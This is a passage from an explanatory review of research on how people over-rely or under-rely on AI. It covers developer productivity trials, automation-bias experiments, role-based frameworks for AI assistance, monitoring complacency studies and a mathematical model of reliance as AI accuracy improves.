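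However, the experiment is only indirect evidence that people can't see AI's limits, because each consultant worked on either the shoe launch or the brand case and never had to decide which kind of task to trust GPT-4 with. AI's limits also change as models improve, so a consultant who learned in 2023 to distrust AI on cases like the brand one might now reject a correct answer from a better model.

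### How METR's measurements changed with newer tools

Trials with software developers show how quickly a measured effect of AI can go out of date. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run two trials in which experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In the first, between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

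METR began the second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. For the ten original developers who took part, tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

These trials measured speed, not how many wrong suggestions developers accepted. They are still relevant because whether a habit of using AI is a mistake depends on how good the AI is. A developer who used AI for every task was probably losing time in early 2025 but probably saving time a year later.

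The size of the change is very uncertain. Both later intervals include zero effect, and METR calls its new data "only very weak evidence" about how much the speedup has grown. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR thinks the trial probably understates the benefit as a result.

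*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks, but 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers were more likely to keep such tasks out of the trial, it missed some of the largest gains.

Asking people how much AI helps them doesn't solve the problem. In a separate survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's trial measured a slowdown during a period that included March 2025. The two results don't strictly conflict, because value and speed are different, but METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Its staff gave the lowest estimates of any group,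 possibly because they knew that people had misjudged the benefits before.

### Experiments in which people did not over-rely

In some experiments, people judged well when to override AI. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 132 people to identify objects such as bears and bicycles in distorted pictures. Each person had help from one of three AI classifiers, one less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. People became more accurate with all three, including the weakest. Their scores came close to a theoretical maximum, which counted a picture as correct if either the person or the AI could identify it.

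Tejeda Lemus and colleagues concluded that participants showed no automation bias, but they tested for an extreme form, in which a person always accepts the AI's answer. By that test, someone who accepted 60% of the AI's errors would count as showing no bias. With the two better classifiers, participants scored about as well as the AI alone, so the clearest evidence that they overrode the AI skilfully comes from the weakest classifier.

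The researchers suggest that the results were good because people are experts at recognising everyday objects, had to state how confident they were in each answer, and learned the correct answer after every picture. The experiment shows that people can rely on AI well under such conditions, but many workplaces lack them. An accountant reviewing an AI's tax advice, for example, may have none of these advantages.

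People can also make an accurate AI worse. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 participants read short accounts of events such as car accidents and hospital stays, and rated how likely each was to be true. They also saw ratings from a fictitious AI lie detector, which was right either 89% or 54% of the time.

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher truthfulness rating than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The more accurate AI scored 0.90 on its own, but the people who saw its ratings scored only 0.76, so they would have done better to copy it. People with the less accurate AI scored 0.57, against 0.54 for the AI alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

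Participants were especially reluctant to accept accusations. When the more accurate AI rated an account as a lie, they moved the rating an average of 17 points out of 100 towards "true", but when it rated an account as true, they moved the rating only about 3 points towards "lie". They also moved further from accusations that the AI made with more confidence. Some of that movement is unavoidable, since a rating at the end of a scale can move in only one direction, but this wouldn't explain why people resisted accusations more than predictions of honesty.

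Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest and expect calling someone a liar to have bad social consequences. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies also departed more from its advice. The result may therefore reflect how people handle accusations more than how they handle advice in general. The complaint about artificial tests also applies here, because the researchers invented the AI and chose its accuracy.

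In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) avoided scripted advice by running a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 working AI systems. Teams agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates, then gave a final answer for points. They missed a chance to adopt a correct suggestion (under-reliance) 3.9% of the time and gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion 1.7% of the time. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate of under-reliance rose to 64.5%.

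Under-reliance was therefore the more common mistake among skilled people facing an AI's natural errors. But the tournament's question writers had aimed to challenge both people and AI, and the AI systems answered only 30% to 80% of the questions correctly.

### How frequent errors can hide complacency

Tests in which the AI errs too often may make people look more careful than they would be with a better AI, because each failure they see gives them a reason to watch the AI closely.

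This happened in the trivia tournament. On some questions, an AI could answer for its team without approval, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could prevent this by muting the AI. In one match, an AI heard the opening clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

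Gor and colleagues found that an AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would mute it. This was mostly sensible, since eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AI on. But teams waited for evidence of trouble, and 73% of their muting decisions came later than ideal. A team with a nearly perfect AI would get few warnings as obvious as the Willy Wonka answer, and would probably still have the AI on when it made a serious mistake.

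Extra AI errors make people more careful only if people notice them. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues' participants saw the right answer after every picture, so each time the AI made a mistake, they learned something about when to distrust it. Their good results may not carry over to an AI that fails once in 50 tries, or to work where nobody reveals the correct answer. Schemmer and colleagues' participants received no feedback after two practice rounds, so an added error could make them more careful only if they spotted it themselves. Frequent errors are therefore less likely to have made that group unusually careful.

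A test in which the AI makes many errors can overstate how many errors people accept, because it gives them more errors to accept than they would normally see. It can also understate how likely people are to accept each error when the AI is rarely wrong.

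## The view that findings belong to a way of working with AI: advisor, autocomplete, agent, delegate

A finding about over-reliance may depend less on how capable the AI was than on how people were using it. Someone who reads an AI's recommendation and then decides sees different information, at different times, than someone who watches an AI do the work. On this view, a result about people taking advice should still hold when a better model gives the advice, but may not hold when the same people let the AI act for them, even if the model hasn't changed.

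The school experiment by Bastani and colleagues partly supports this view, because the harm to students depended on whether they used GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot or as a tutor. But both groups were asking an AI for help, so a broad label such as "advisor" would have hidden this difference.

### One billing error in four roles

The four roles differ in who does the work and when the person can step in. An advisor only recommends, autocomplete adds to something the person is making, an agent acts while the person watches, and a delegate works unsupervised. Researchers have not agreed on a classification, and this is a working one.

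Suppose a programmer has to change a phone company's billing program so that customers who cancel partway through a month get a refund for the unused days. In every role, the AI makes the same mistake of treating each month as 30 days long. This is a silent error, one with no visible sign of failure. The program runs, and a test with a June cancellation passes. But a customer who cancels after ten days of February gets back 20/30 of the fee (67%) instead of 18/28 (64%).

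With an advisor, the programmer describes the problem and reads a suggested formula. The program doesn't change until she adds the formula, so she can check it first, or work out her own and compare the two.

With autocomplete, she starts writing the refund calculation and the tool suggests the rest of the line in grey text. She can check the suggestion in the moment before she accepts it with one key, or later when she rereads or runs the code.

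With an agent, she asks for the fix and watches the steps appear in a list. The agent opens files, rewrites the calculation, runs the tests and asks permission to update customer records. She can stop the agent before a step, or undo the step afterwards if possible.

With a delegate, she assigns the job on Monday and returns on Tuesday to a finished change, a summary and passing test results. She can check only the result. If she also let the AI deploy the fix, customers may receive wrong refunds before she reviews anything.

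| Role | One act of reliance | Over-reliance on the billing job | A measure that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Adopting a recommendation | She drops her own correct formula for the 30-day one | Share of wrong recommendations that replace a right answer |
| Autocomplete | Keeping a suggestion | The 30-day line is still in the program she releases | Share of wrong suggestions that remain in the finished work |
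| Agent | Approving a step or letting it run | She approves the update to customer records without reading the formula | Share of wrong steps that take effect although she could have stopped them |
| Delegate | Handing over the job, then using the result | She releases the fix because the tests passed | Share of faulty jobs that go into use |

Counting the suggestions people accept would exaggerate how much they rely on autocomplete. Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022), in *Grounded Copilot*, watched 20 programmers use GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. One accepted a 40-line block because "it's close enough to what I want that I can modify it". Another accepted 15 lines and immediately deleted most of their content, keeping only the structure.

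If a company delegates refunds to an AI and reviews none of them, every wrong refund goes through. The over-reliance rate is then 100% however attentive the staff are, so it is more useful to ask whether delegating the job was a good decision, given how often the AI errs and how much the errors cost.

The rates also count different things, so they can't be compared across roles. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to finish a job and gets each one right 98% of the time. If its errors are independent and it never corrects them, someone who approves everything will approve an error in 2% of steps but in about 64% of jobs. With an advisor that is right 98% of the time and answers one question per job, the same person would get a wrong result in only 2% of jobs.

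### How published schemes divide the same ground

Ranking machines by how much they do alone is an old idea. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that the scale runs from fully manual work to a machine that completes the task alone. The levels in between differ in whether the machine suggests or decides, whether the person approves or vetoes its choice, and what it tells the person. Critics object that such levels don't describe how person and machine interact. Autocomplete shows the problem, because a programmer may accept dozens of fragments in an hour without thinking of any of them as a decision.

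In *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), Gomez and colleagues reviewed 105 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2013 to June 2023. They classified the studies' 131 sequences of interaction by the order of events and found seven patterns. In 67 sequences people saw the AI's answer together with the problem, and in 28 they answered first and saw the AI's answer afterwards. Only nine involved delegation, and in some of those the AI passed cases to the person. Most of the evidence in the review is therefore about AI as an advisor. However, the review covered only decision tasks and left out robots and games, so it would have missed some research on other roles.

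The two most common patterns both count as advisors in the four-way split, yet they can produce different behaviour. In the image-labelling experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, people who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice followed it less often. Two advisor studies may therefore get different results because of whether people answered before or after seeing the advice.

Newer schemes cover AI that takes actions. The Human Agency Scale, from *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), has five levels. At H1 the AI needs no human involvement, at H3 the human and the AI are equal partners, and at H5 the AI can't function without continuous human involvement.

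Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* after the user's role. To show how the levels differ, they imagine asking one agent to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy.

- **Operator:** the user plans the research, and the agent offers search terms, summaries and code completions.
- **Collaborator:** the two divide the work, and the user can edit the agent's part or take it over.
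- **Consultant:** the agent leads and asks for the user's views, but the user can't take control directly.
- **Approver:** the user supplies passwords and signs off on important actions.
- **Observer:** the user can read a log and switch the agent off.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents this scheme alongside an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, which names the AI's role instead of the user's. In the earlier scheme, a "consultant" is an AI that helps when asked, while in Feng and colleagues' scheme the consultant is the user, whom the agent consults. Readers therefore can't assume that a label means the same thing in two papers.

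In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 real incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and AI. They also recorded whether the person was involved in each of the AI's contributions (low autonomy) or the AI took the lead (high autonomy). All 12 kinds occurred at both levels, but they took different forms. One kind is an error that nobody notices before it affects other people or later work. At low autonomy, the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a A$440,000 report with fabricated research and quotations, which were discovered only after publication. At high autonomy, a coding agent from the company Lovable wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 apps were released with the faulty check.

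Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how a company sets up the AI as well as on the model. This is close to the role-based view, but their incidents involve different products and tasks, so they can't show how much of the difference came from the setup. About 65% of the incidents were at low autonomy. That doesn't show that low autonomy is more dangerous, because the databases contain only reported failures and don't record how often people used each kind of AI without trouble.

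The table shows roughly where the four roles fall on each scheme.

| Scheme | Advisor | Autocomplete | Agent | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Machine suggests, person decides | No clear place | Machine acts after approval or unless vetoed | Machine acts alone |
| Gomez and colleagues | Most of the seven patterns | No clear place | Largely outside the review | Delegation |
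| Barke and colleagues | Exploration, in part | Acceleration | Not covered | Not covered |
| Human Agency Scale | H4 | H4 or H5 | H2 or H3 | H1 or H2 |
| Feng and colleagues | Operator | Operator | Collaborator, consultant or approver | Observer |
| Wang and colleagues | Low autonomy | Low autonomy | Mostly high autonomy | High autonomy |

The schemes disagree most about the less autonomous uses. Feng and colleagues put a chatbot's answer and a code completion in the same level, although a person may study the answer for minutes and accept the completion in under a second. That difference matters a good deal to someone who wants to know whether people notice errors, though it may not matter to someone deciding how much autonomy to allow.

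### What 250,000 conversations show about who leads

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines these roles in ordinary use, drawing on 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot on Claude.ai from two weeks of April and May 2026. Anthropic ran its own analysis tool on the conversations, using labels the researchers had designed, and gave the researchers grouped results so that nobody read individual chats.

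On the Human Agency Scale, 72% of conversations were at H4, where the person leads and the AI assists. The AI worked alone or with minimal human input (H1 and H2) in 18.2%. That share varied greatly with the task:

| Task | AI worked alone or nearly alone |
|---|---|
| Making presentation slides | 58.7% |
| Converting documents between formats | 53.3% |
| Creating spreadsheets | 42.9% |
| Personal medical guidance | 4.9% |
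| Fixing consumer hardware | 4.2% |

Shao and colleagues stress that the task alone doesn't determine the role, since conversations about nearly every kind of task spanned the whole scale. Some people closely directed the making of their slides, while others typed one request and accepted the result. But with a range from 4% to 59%, the task is still a strong clue to the role. A study that compared reliance among slide-makers and patients would therefore be comparing different mixtures of roles as well as different tasks.

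The 18.2% is not an estimate of how much work people hand to AI in general, because the sample excludes Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's products for work in which the AI acts, where most agents and delegates would be expected. The researchers also tested each label on only ten conversations, taken from another dataset. At first, the AI's labels matched their own 56% of the time. They rewrote the instructions until the match was perfect on those ten, which gives little idea of the accuracy on the quarter of a million conversations in the sample.

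Leading a conversation also doesn't protect people from over-reliance. A patient who asks ten well-directed questions can still believe a wrong answer to the last one. The study describes who leads but doesn't measure whether the output people used was right.

### Choosing an AI to advise, draft or act

People may also want different things from AI in different roles. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested this with 121 people in the US and the UK. Each participant filled in a questionnaire about personal values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. Three chatbots replied to each dilemma. For someone who valued caring for friends above achievement, they argued as follows:

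- One recommended the party because being there shows care. It matched both the decision that the participant's values favoured and the reasons.
- One recommended the party because it would strengthen the participant's reputation. It matched only the decision.
- One recommended staying home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. It matched only the reasons.

When participants chose which chatbot they would ask for advice, they picked the one that matched only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that matched both their reasons and their decision 31%, and the one that matched only their decision 29%.

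Participants then imagined using the chatbots for new tasks, including apologising to someone, screening job candidates and dividing a charity donation. They could refuse all three chatbots. For the same six tasks, they refused 12% of the time when the chatbot would only advise and 38% when it would act for them. They refused 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, but the drafting questions used different situations, so that figure is less comparable.

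The preference for a chatbot that shared people's reasons but not their conclusion also faded in the new tasks. The balance shifted by about 13 percentage points from the earlier choices towards the chatbot that shared both. The experiment can't establish that people welcome disagreement from an advisor but want agreement from an agent, because participants had read the chatbots' replies to the first dilemmas but chose for the new tasks without seeing what the chatbots would do. Among participants willing to let a chatbot act, no chatbot was clearly preferred.

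The rise from 12% to 38% is stronger evidence, since the tasks and the chatbots stayed the same while the role changed. But it concerns willingness to use AI in an imagined situation, and the experiment didn't test whether people accept wrong outputs. It also suggests that differences in who chooses to use AI could distort comparisons between roles. Most advice experiments give everyone the AI's answer, including people who would never have asked for it. If wary people refuse to let AI act for them, the people who do use agents will be more trusting, and they might accept more errors than participants in an advice experiment even if the role itself made no difference.

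### Whether roles predict reliance better than accuracy or stakes do

A fair test would show people the same wrong outputs from an AI in several roles, and also vary how accurate the AI had been and how serious an error would be. Nobody appears to have published one. Existing evidence is mostly about which role people choose for the AI, and accuracy and stakes both influence that choice.

In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) surveyed people about 100 tasks and collected about ten responses for each. Respondents chose between doing the task without AI, leading with the AI's help, letting the AI lead, and full automation. How much they wanted to hand over was most strongly linked to their trust in the AI's ability and values. It had no significant link to risk, which included the harm a failure would do. On average, people didn't want full automation for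 any of the tasks.

The survey is old, and it asked for preferences about AI that most respondents had never used. If the pattern still holds, people who believe an AI is accurate tend to give it a more independent role. Differences between people who use AI as an advisor and people who use it as a delegate would then partly reflect how good they think their AI is.

Stakes seem to matter more in practice than they did in the survey. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 software developers in Bangladesh and watched another 14 at work. The developers readily let AI write code but made the decisions they considered critical themselves. Irons and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, also list high stakes among the reasons for an organisation to keep people involved. If people and organisations follow such rules, agents and delegates will get the less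 dangerous work. A low rate of serious errors that people accept from AI in those roles could then reflect easier or safer tasks.

Stakes also change what people do, even when the AI's role stays roughly the same. Shao and colleagues sorted their conversations into four tiers, from private tasks that are easy to undo to tasks that are irreversible or have major financial, legal or public effects. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns in the lowest tier and 12.4 in the highest, and the share in which people used the output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. The share in which people substantially reworked the output rose to 60% in the third tier but dropped to 52% in the highest, where more people asked for explanations instead, perhaps because they knew too little about the subject to rewrite the answer themselves.

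In Park and colleagues' experiment, changing the AI's role from advising to acting raised refusals by 26 percentage points, while changing the task from a personal message to a decision that affected other people, such as screening job candidates, raised them by only two or three. This gives some support to the role-based view, although affecting other people is only a rough proxy for high stakes, and the experiment didn't vary accuracy.

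The case for grouping findings by role is strongest when it concerns what a person is able to check. Even a careful person cannot stop a step that a delegate finished overnight, however accurate the model or trivial the job. But the evidence gives no reason to ignore accuracy and stakes when predicting whether people will use the chances to check that they do have. A study of people advised by a 70% accurate AI may be a poor guide to how people use a 98% accurate one, even though the AI's role is the same.

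### When one product moves between roles

Barke and colleagues found that programmers using Copilot alternated between two modes. In acceleration, a programmer already knew what to write and used the tool as autocomplete. She quickly scanned a suggestion for expected names or a familiar structure, then accepted it or kept typing. In exploration, she didn't know how to proceed, so she described what she wanted in a comment and compared up to ten suggestions, much as she might have searched a forum for advice.

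To check code, programmers read it line by line and looked up documentation when exploring, but relied on quick recognition and on running the program when accelerating. The same person switched between modes within a session of 20 to 40 minutes, depending mainly on whether they understood the next part of the job. In total, participants spent about 249 minutes interacting with the tool in exploration and 105 in acceleration.

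Putting more effort into checking suggestions in exploration mode didn't always protect participants from errors. When a pattern appeared in many suggestions, several took that as a sign it was right, though all the suggestions came from the same model. One participant couldn't finish the task because a suggestion opened a file for reading instead of writing, and the participant spent a long time trying to fix something else. The study had only 20 participants and didn't count how many wrong suggestions they kept, so it can show that people check differently in the two modes but not in which mode they over-rely more.

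A product's name therefore doesn't reliably show what role the AI is playing. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) allows the same AI a different level of autonomy for each task and setting. Even one level per task may be too coarse, because the programmers Barke and colleagues studied changed modes in the middle of a task. Shao and colleagues gave each conversation a single level, which would hide the changes when a user asks for advice, argues with it and then tells the AI to write the whole document.

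Combining data from different modes can produce a misleading trend. Suppose programmers keep 40% of wrong suggestions when accelerating and 10% when exploring. If half of the wrong suggestions arise in each mode, programmers keep 25% overall. Now suppose a better model lets them accelerate more often, so that 90% of the wrong suggestions arise in that mode. The overall rate rises to 37%, although nobody has become less careful in either mode. To avoid this, researchers would have to label the mode of each exchange and report a separate rate for each mode.

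### If better AI changes the roles

The main objection to the role-based view is that the roles themselves change as AI becomes more capable. People used AI to complete lines of code when it couldn't reliably write a program. One of Barke and colleagues' participants responded to a long, correct suggestion with "I'm gonna be a guy who comments!" In 2022 that was mostly a joke, and another participant who tried to let Copilot do everything made the least progress on that task. By 2026, Latif and colleagues described managing an agent through general instructions as an established practice called "vibe coding". A precise finding about how people accept single lines of code is of little use once few people work that way.

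Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy can be chosen separately from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) takes a middle position, in which an agent's abilities limit how much autonomy it may have, and the organisation decides how much to allow within that limit.

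Yet under the test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning levels, an agent's level depends partly on its capability. An evaluator first runs the agent without user help. If it completes enough of the tasks, it gets the highest level. Otherwise, the evaluator adds more human involvement each round until it succeeds. The same product with a better model would need less help and so get a higher level, even if its developer hadn't changed how much it should ask the user. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which may be far less than the supervision its developer or user chooses to keep.

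In some settings the advisor role might disappear. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a mathematical model of people who treat an AI's advice as new evidence even when it rests on facts they have already considered, so they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. When the overlap is large, the model implies that advice is never the best arrangement, and that as AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the person working alone to the AI working alone. An organisation that followed this result would never use AI as an advisor in those settings, which is the arrangement most over-reliance experiments have studied.

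The objection shows that a finding tied to a role can become less important without becoming false. How people treat AI advice will matter for as long as they take it. On Claude.ai in the spring of 2026, people still led most conversations, and they rarely left medical questions to the AI alone. That could change if they come to see AI as more able, as Lubars and Tan's survey would suggest, or it could last because people want to make some decisions themselves. Where work does move from advisors to agents, the evidence has to come from studies that measure how people fail when supervising agents, because the advice experiments don't measure that.

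## Whether people check less as AI becomes more accurate

People can catch an AI's errors only if they check its work. Most experiments that varied a system's reliability found that people check a more reliable system less, as the persistence view predicts. They can still accept fewer errors overall if the AI's error rate falls by a larger factor than the share of errors they accept rises.

A lapse in checking can do more harm when the person was more careful before. If someone who catches half of an AI's errors stops checking entirely, the share she accepts doubles. If she had been catching 95%, the share would rise twentyfold, and the AI would have to make only a twentieth as many errors to compensate.

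### Experiments with automated monitoring

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people run a simulated flight for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched the gauges for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was catching far fewer of the routine's failures than the other group. When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

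The experiment compared constant reliability with varying reliability, so it does not prove that people watch a more reliable machine less closely. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a version with 24 people in more detail. There were 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes, and the routine caught 14 of them at its high setting (87.5%) and nine at its low setting (56.25%). Among people whose routine stayed at one setting, the high and low groups did not differ significantly in how well they caught its failures. People whose routine kept changing were catching more than 80% of failures after the first 40 minutes.

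If the two constant groups did catch the same share of failures, the people with the better routine let far fewer malfunctions through, because that routine left them only two to catch every ten minutes instead of seven. But the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate difference in the share each group caught. Both reliability levels are also low by today's standards. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency might still do harm if a system that was 99% reliable then failed completely, but they did not test such a system.

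Other researchers did find an effect of reliability itself. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. As the system became more reliable, people trusted it more and monitored it less well. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which declined further as they gained experience with the system. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) appears to describe the same two studies and adds that the difficulty of the monitoring task was one of the strongest influences on performance.

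Part of this work tested whether people would notice a single failure across three sessions. This is closer to using a very good AI than a test with a failure every minute or two. But a test with only one failure can't show whether people would become careful again after learning they had missed it.

Another well-known result concerns how much of a job automation does, rather than how often it is right. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined data from 18 experiments. As Johnson (2025) summarises it, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but left people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering from failures. This is useful evidence about moving from AI advisors to agents, but it has little bearing on replacing an advisor with a more accurate one.

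### How far checking falls

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) estimates how much checking changes with reliability. Schuler searched more than 20,000 records and found 22 suitable studies, in which people did one task by hand while an automated alarm helped with another. He separated people who followed the alarm blindly from those who first cross-checked it against the underlying information. He also treated alarms and silences separately, because a system whose alarms are trustworthy can still miss problems.

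The share of alarms that people cross-checked fell by about 5 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the chance that an alarm was genuine, and the share of silences they cross-checked fell by about 9 points for every 10-point rise in the chance that a silence was correct. These estimates come from only three articles on alarms and two on silences, so their exact size is uncertain.

Even by the steeper estimate, people would miss fewer events with a more accurate system. Suppose people check 35% of silences when 80% of silences are correct, and that checking always reveals an event the system missed. By Schuler's estimate, they would check about 19% of silences when 98% are correct. The number of events missed by both the system and the person would fall from 13 to fewer than two per 100 silences.

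Schuler estimated that people switch from mostly checking to mostly following blindly when alarms are genuine about 70% of the time, or when silences are correct about 60% of the time. Wickens and Dixon's 2007 review of earlier experiments put a different threshold, the reliability below which automation stops helping people, at about 70%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, which draws on that review, puts it nearer 75% and notes that people may keep depending on a system below this level even when they would do better to ignore it. We can infer little from either threshold about an AI that is right 95% or 99% of the time, except that most people would probably follow it without checking.

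One experiment suggests that small differences in accuracy still matter when accuracy is already high. As Schuler describes it, Gérard and Manzey (2010) reduced the share of genuine alarms from 90% to 70%, and blind following of alarms fell by roughly 25%. For silences, a reduction from 98% correct to 93% produced a similar fall. That five-point reduction means seven missed events in 100 silences instead of two. If people respond to how often a system fails, an improvement from 98% to 99.8% could also reduce checking noticeably, since it removes nine failures out of ten.

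People may still rely too little on a highly accurate system, however. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested an aid that gave a level of certainty with each judgement. The aid's sensitivity corresponds to about 93% accuracy if signals and non-signals are equally common and the aid favours neither answer. People using it performed poorly, and combined its judgements with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs. The researchers saw this as strong evidence of under-reliance.

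### When errors become very rare

Someone who reviews an excellent AI's work is like an airport baggage screener, in that nearly everything she inspects is fine. Visual search studies have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. For the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, they spotted only 27%.

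If reviewers of AI behaved the same way, more errors could get past them as the AI improved. Suppose an AI errs in 1% of its outputs and a reviewer catches 92% of the errors. In 100,000 outputs, the AI makes 1,000 errors and 80 get past her. A new version errs in only 0.15% of outputs, but she now catches just 27% of the errors. It makes 150 errors and about 110 get past her, over a third more than before. The number rises because she caught so many of the first version's errors. If she had caught only half of them, 500 would have got past her, and the new version would have reduced that to about 110.

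The example probably exaggerates the danger. The game's percentages apply to each kind of item, and players searched for dozens of kinds at once, so they found something illegal far more often than once in 700 tries. The closest parallel is an AI that makes many familiar mistakes and a few very unusual ones. Its reviewers might keep catching the familiar ones while missing most of the unusual ones.

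Some of these misses are also easy to prevent. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that many of the resulting misses disappear if people can correct an answer they have just given. According to Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, people also seem to demand stronger evidence before they report a rare target, and they give up sooner when they haven't found one. A button to undo an approval would help reviewers who answer too quickly, but not those who stop reading before they reach the error.

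### A model in which better AI leads to worse decisions

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, used a mathematical model to show how people could make worse decisions with a better AI, even if they respond sensibly to it. A recruiter must decide whether a job candidate is good or bad. An AI gives the candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the AI's precision is a number *a*, which is at least 1. The score follows one of two probability densities:

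- **Good candidates:** a·s^(a−1)
- **Bad candidates:** a·(1−s)^(a−1)

When *a* is 1, good and bad candidates are equally likely to get any score, so the AI is useless. As *a* grows, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and bad candidates' scores near 0.

If a share *p* of all candidates are good, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a candidate with score *s* is good:

**P = p·s^(a−1) ÷ [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]**

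The recruiter earns 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. If she goes along with the AI, she is right with probability P when she hires and 1−P when she rejects. If she examines the candidate herself, she is always right, but the effort lowers her payoff by C, to 1−C. Examining the candidate is therefore worthwhile only when P lies between C and 1−C, so she skips it when the AI leaves little doubt.

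Suppose half of the candidates are good and C is 0.2, so the recruiter examines anyone whose chance of being good is between 20% and 80%. With *a* = 2, the formula reduces to P = s, so she examines candidates who score between 0.2 and 0.8. Without examining them, she rejects the 4% (0.2²) of good candidates who score below 0.2 and hires the 4% of bad candidates who score above 0.8. She therefore makes the wrong decision 4% of the time. If the AI decided alone and hired everyone who scored above 0.5, it would be wrong 25% (0.5²) of the time.

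For other values of *a* above 1, she stops looking below a score of t = 1 ÷ (1 + 4^(1/(a−1))), and her error rate is t^a. The table gives the results for *a* = 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 4, and for an AI that is 98% accurate.

| Accuracy of AI alone | Candidates she examines | Share of AI's errors she accepts | Her final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 90% | 4% | 1.4% |
| 75% | 60% | 16% | 4.0% |
| 82% | 39% | 24% | 4.3% |
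| 94% | 12% | 36% | 2.2% |
| 98% | 4% | 40% | 0.8% |

Her decisions get worse until the AI is about 80% accurate and then improve. Her over-reliance rate rises throughout the table, even where the number of errors she accepts is falling. Progress would look harmful in an experiment comparing AIs that are 65% and 75% accurate, but beneficial in one comparing AIs that are 82% and 98% accurate.

The recruiter's own payoff, after subtracting her effort, rises steadily with the AI's accuracy, from about 0.81 with the 65% accurate AI to 0.98 with the 98% accurate one. Her employer is worse off over part of that range because it is harmed by wrong decisions but doesn't benefit from the effort she saves. An employer could reduce this conflict by paying more for accuracy or by making candidates easier to examine.

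The very good results with weak AI come from the assumption that examining a candidate always leads to the right decision. With a useless AI, the recruiter examines everyone and never makes a mistake, so relying on a better AI can only add errors. Few people are that accurate. Suppose instead that examining a candidate gives the right answer 90% of the time, with the effort penalty set at 0.1 so that she examines the same candidates as before. Her error rate is then 10% with a useless AI, 10.4% with the 65% accurate AI, 10.0% at 75%, 8.2% at 82% and 3.4% at 94%, so the range of accuracy in which AI help increases her errors has almost disappeared.

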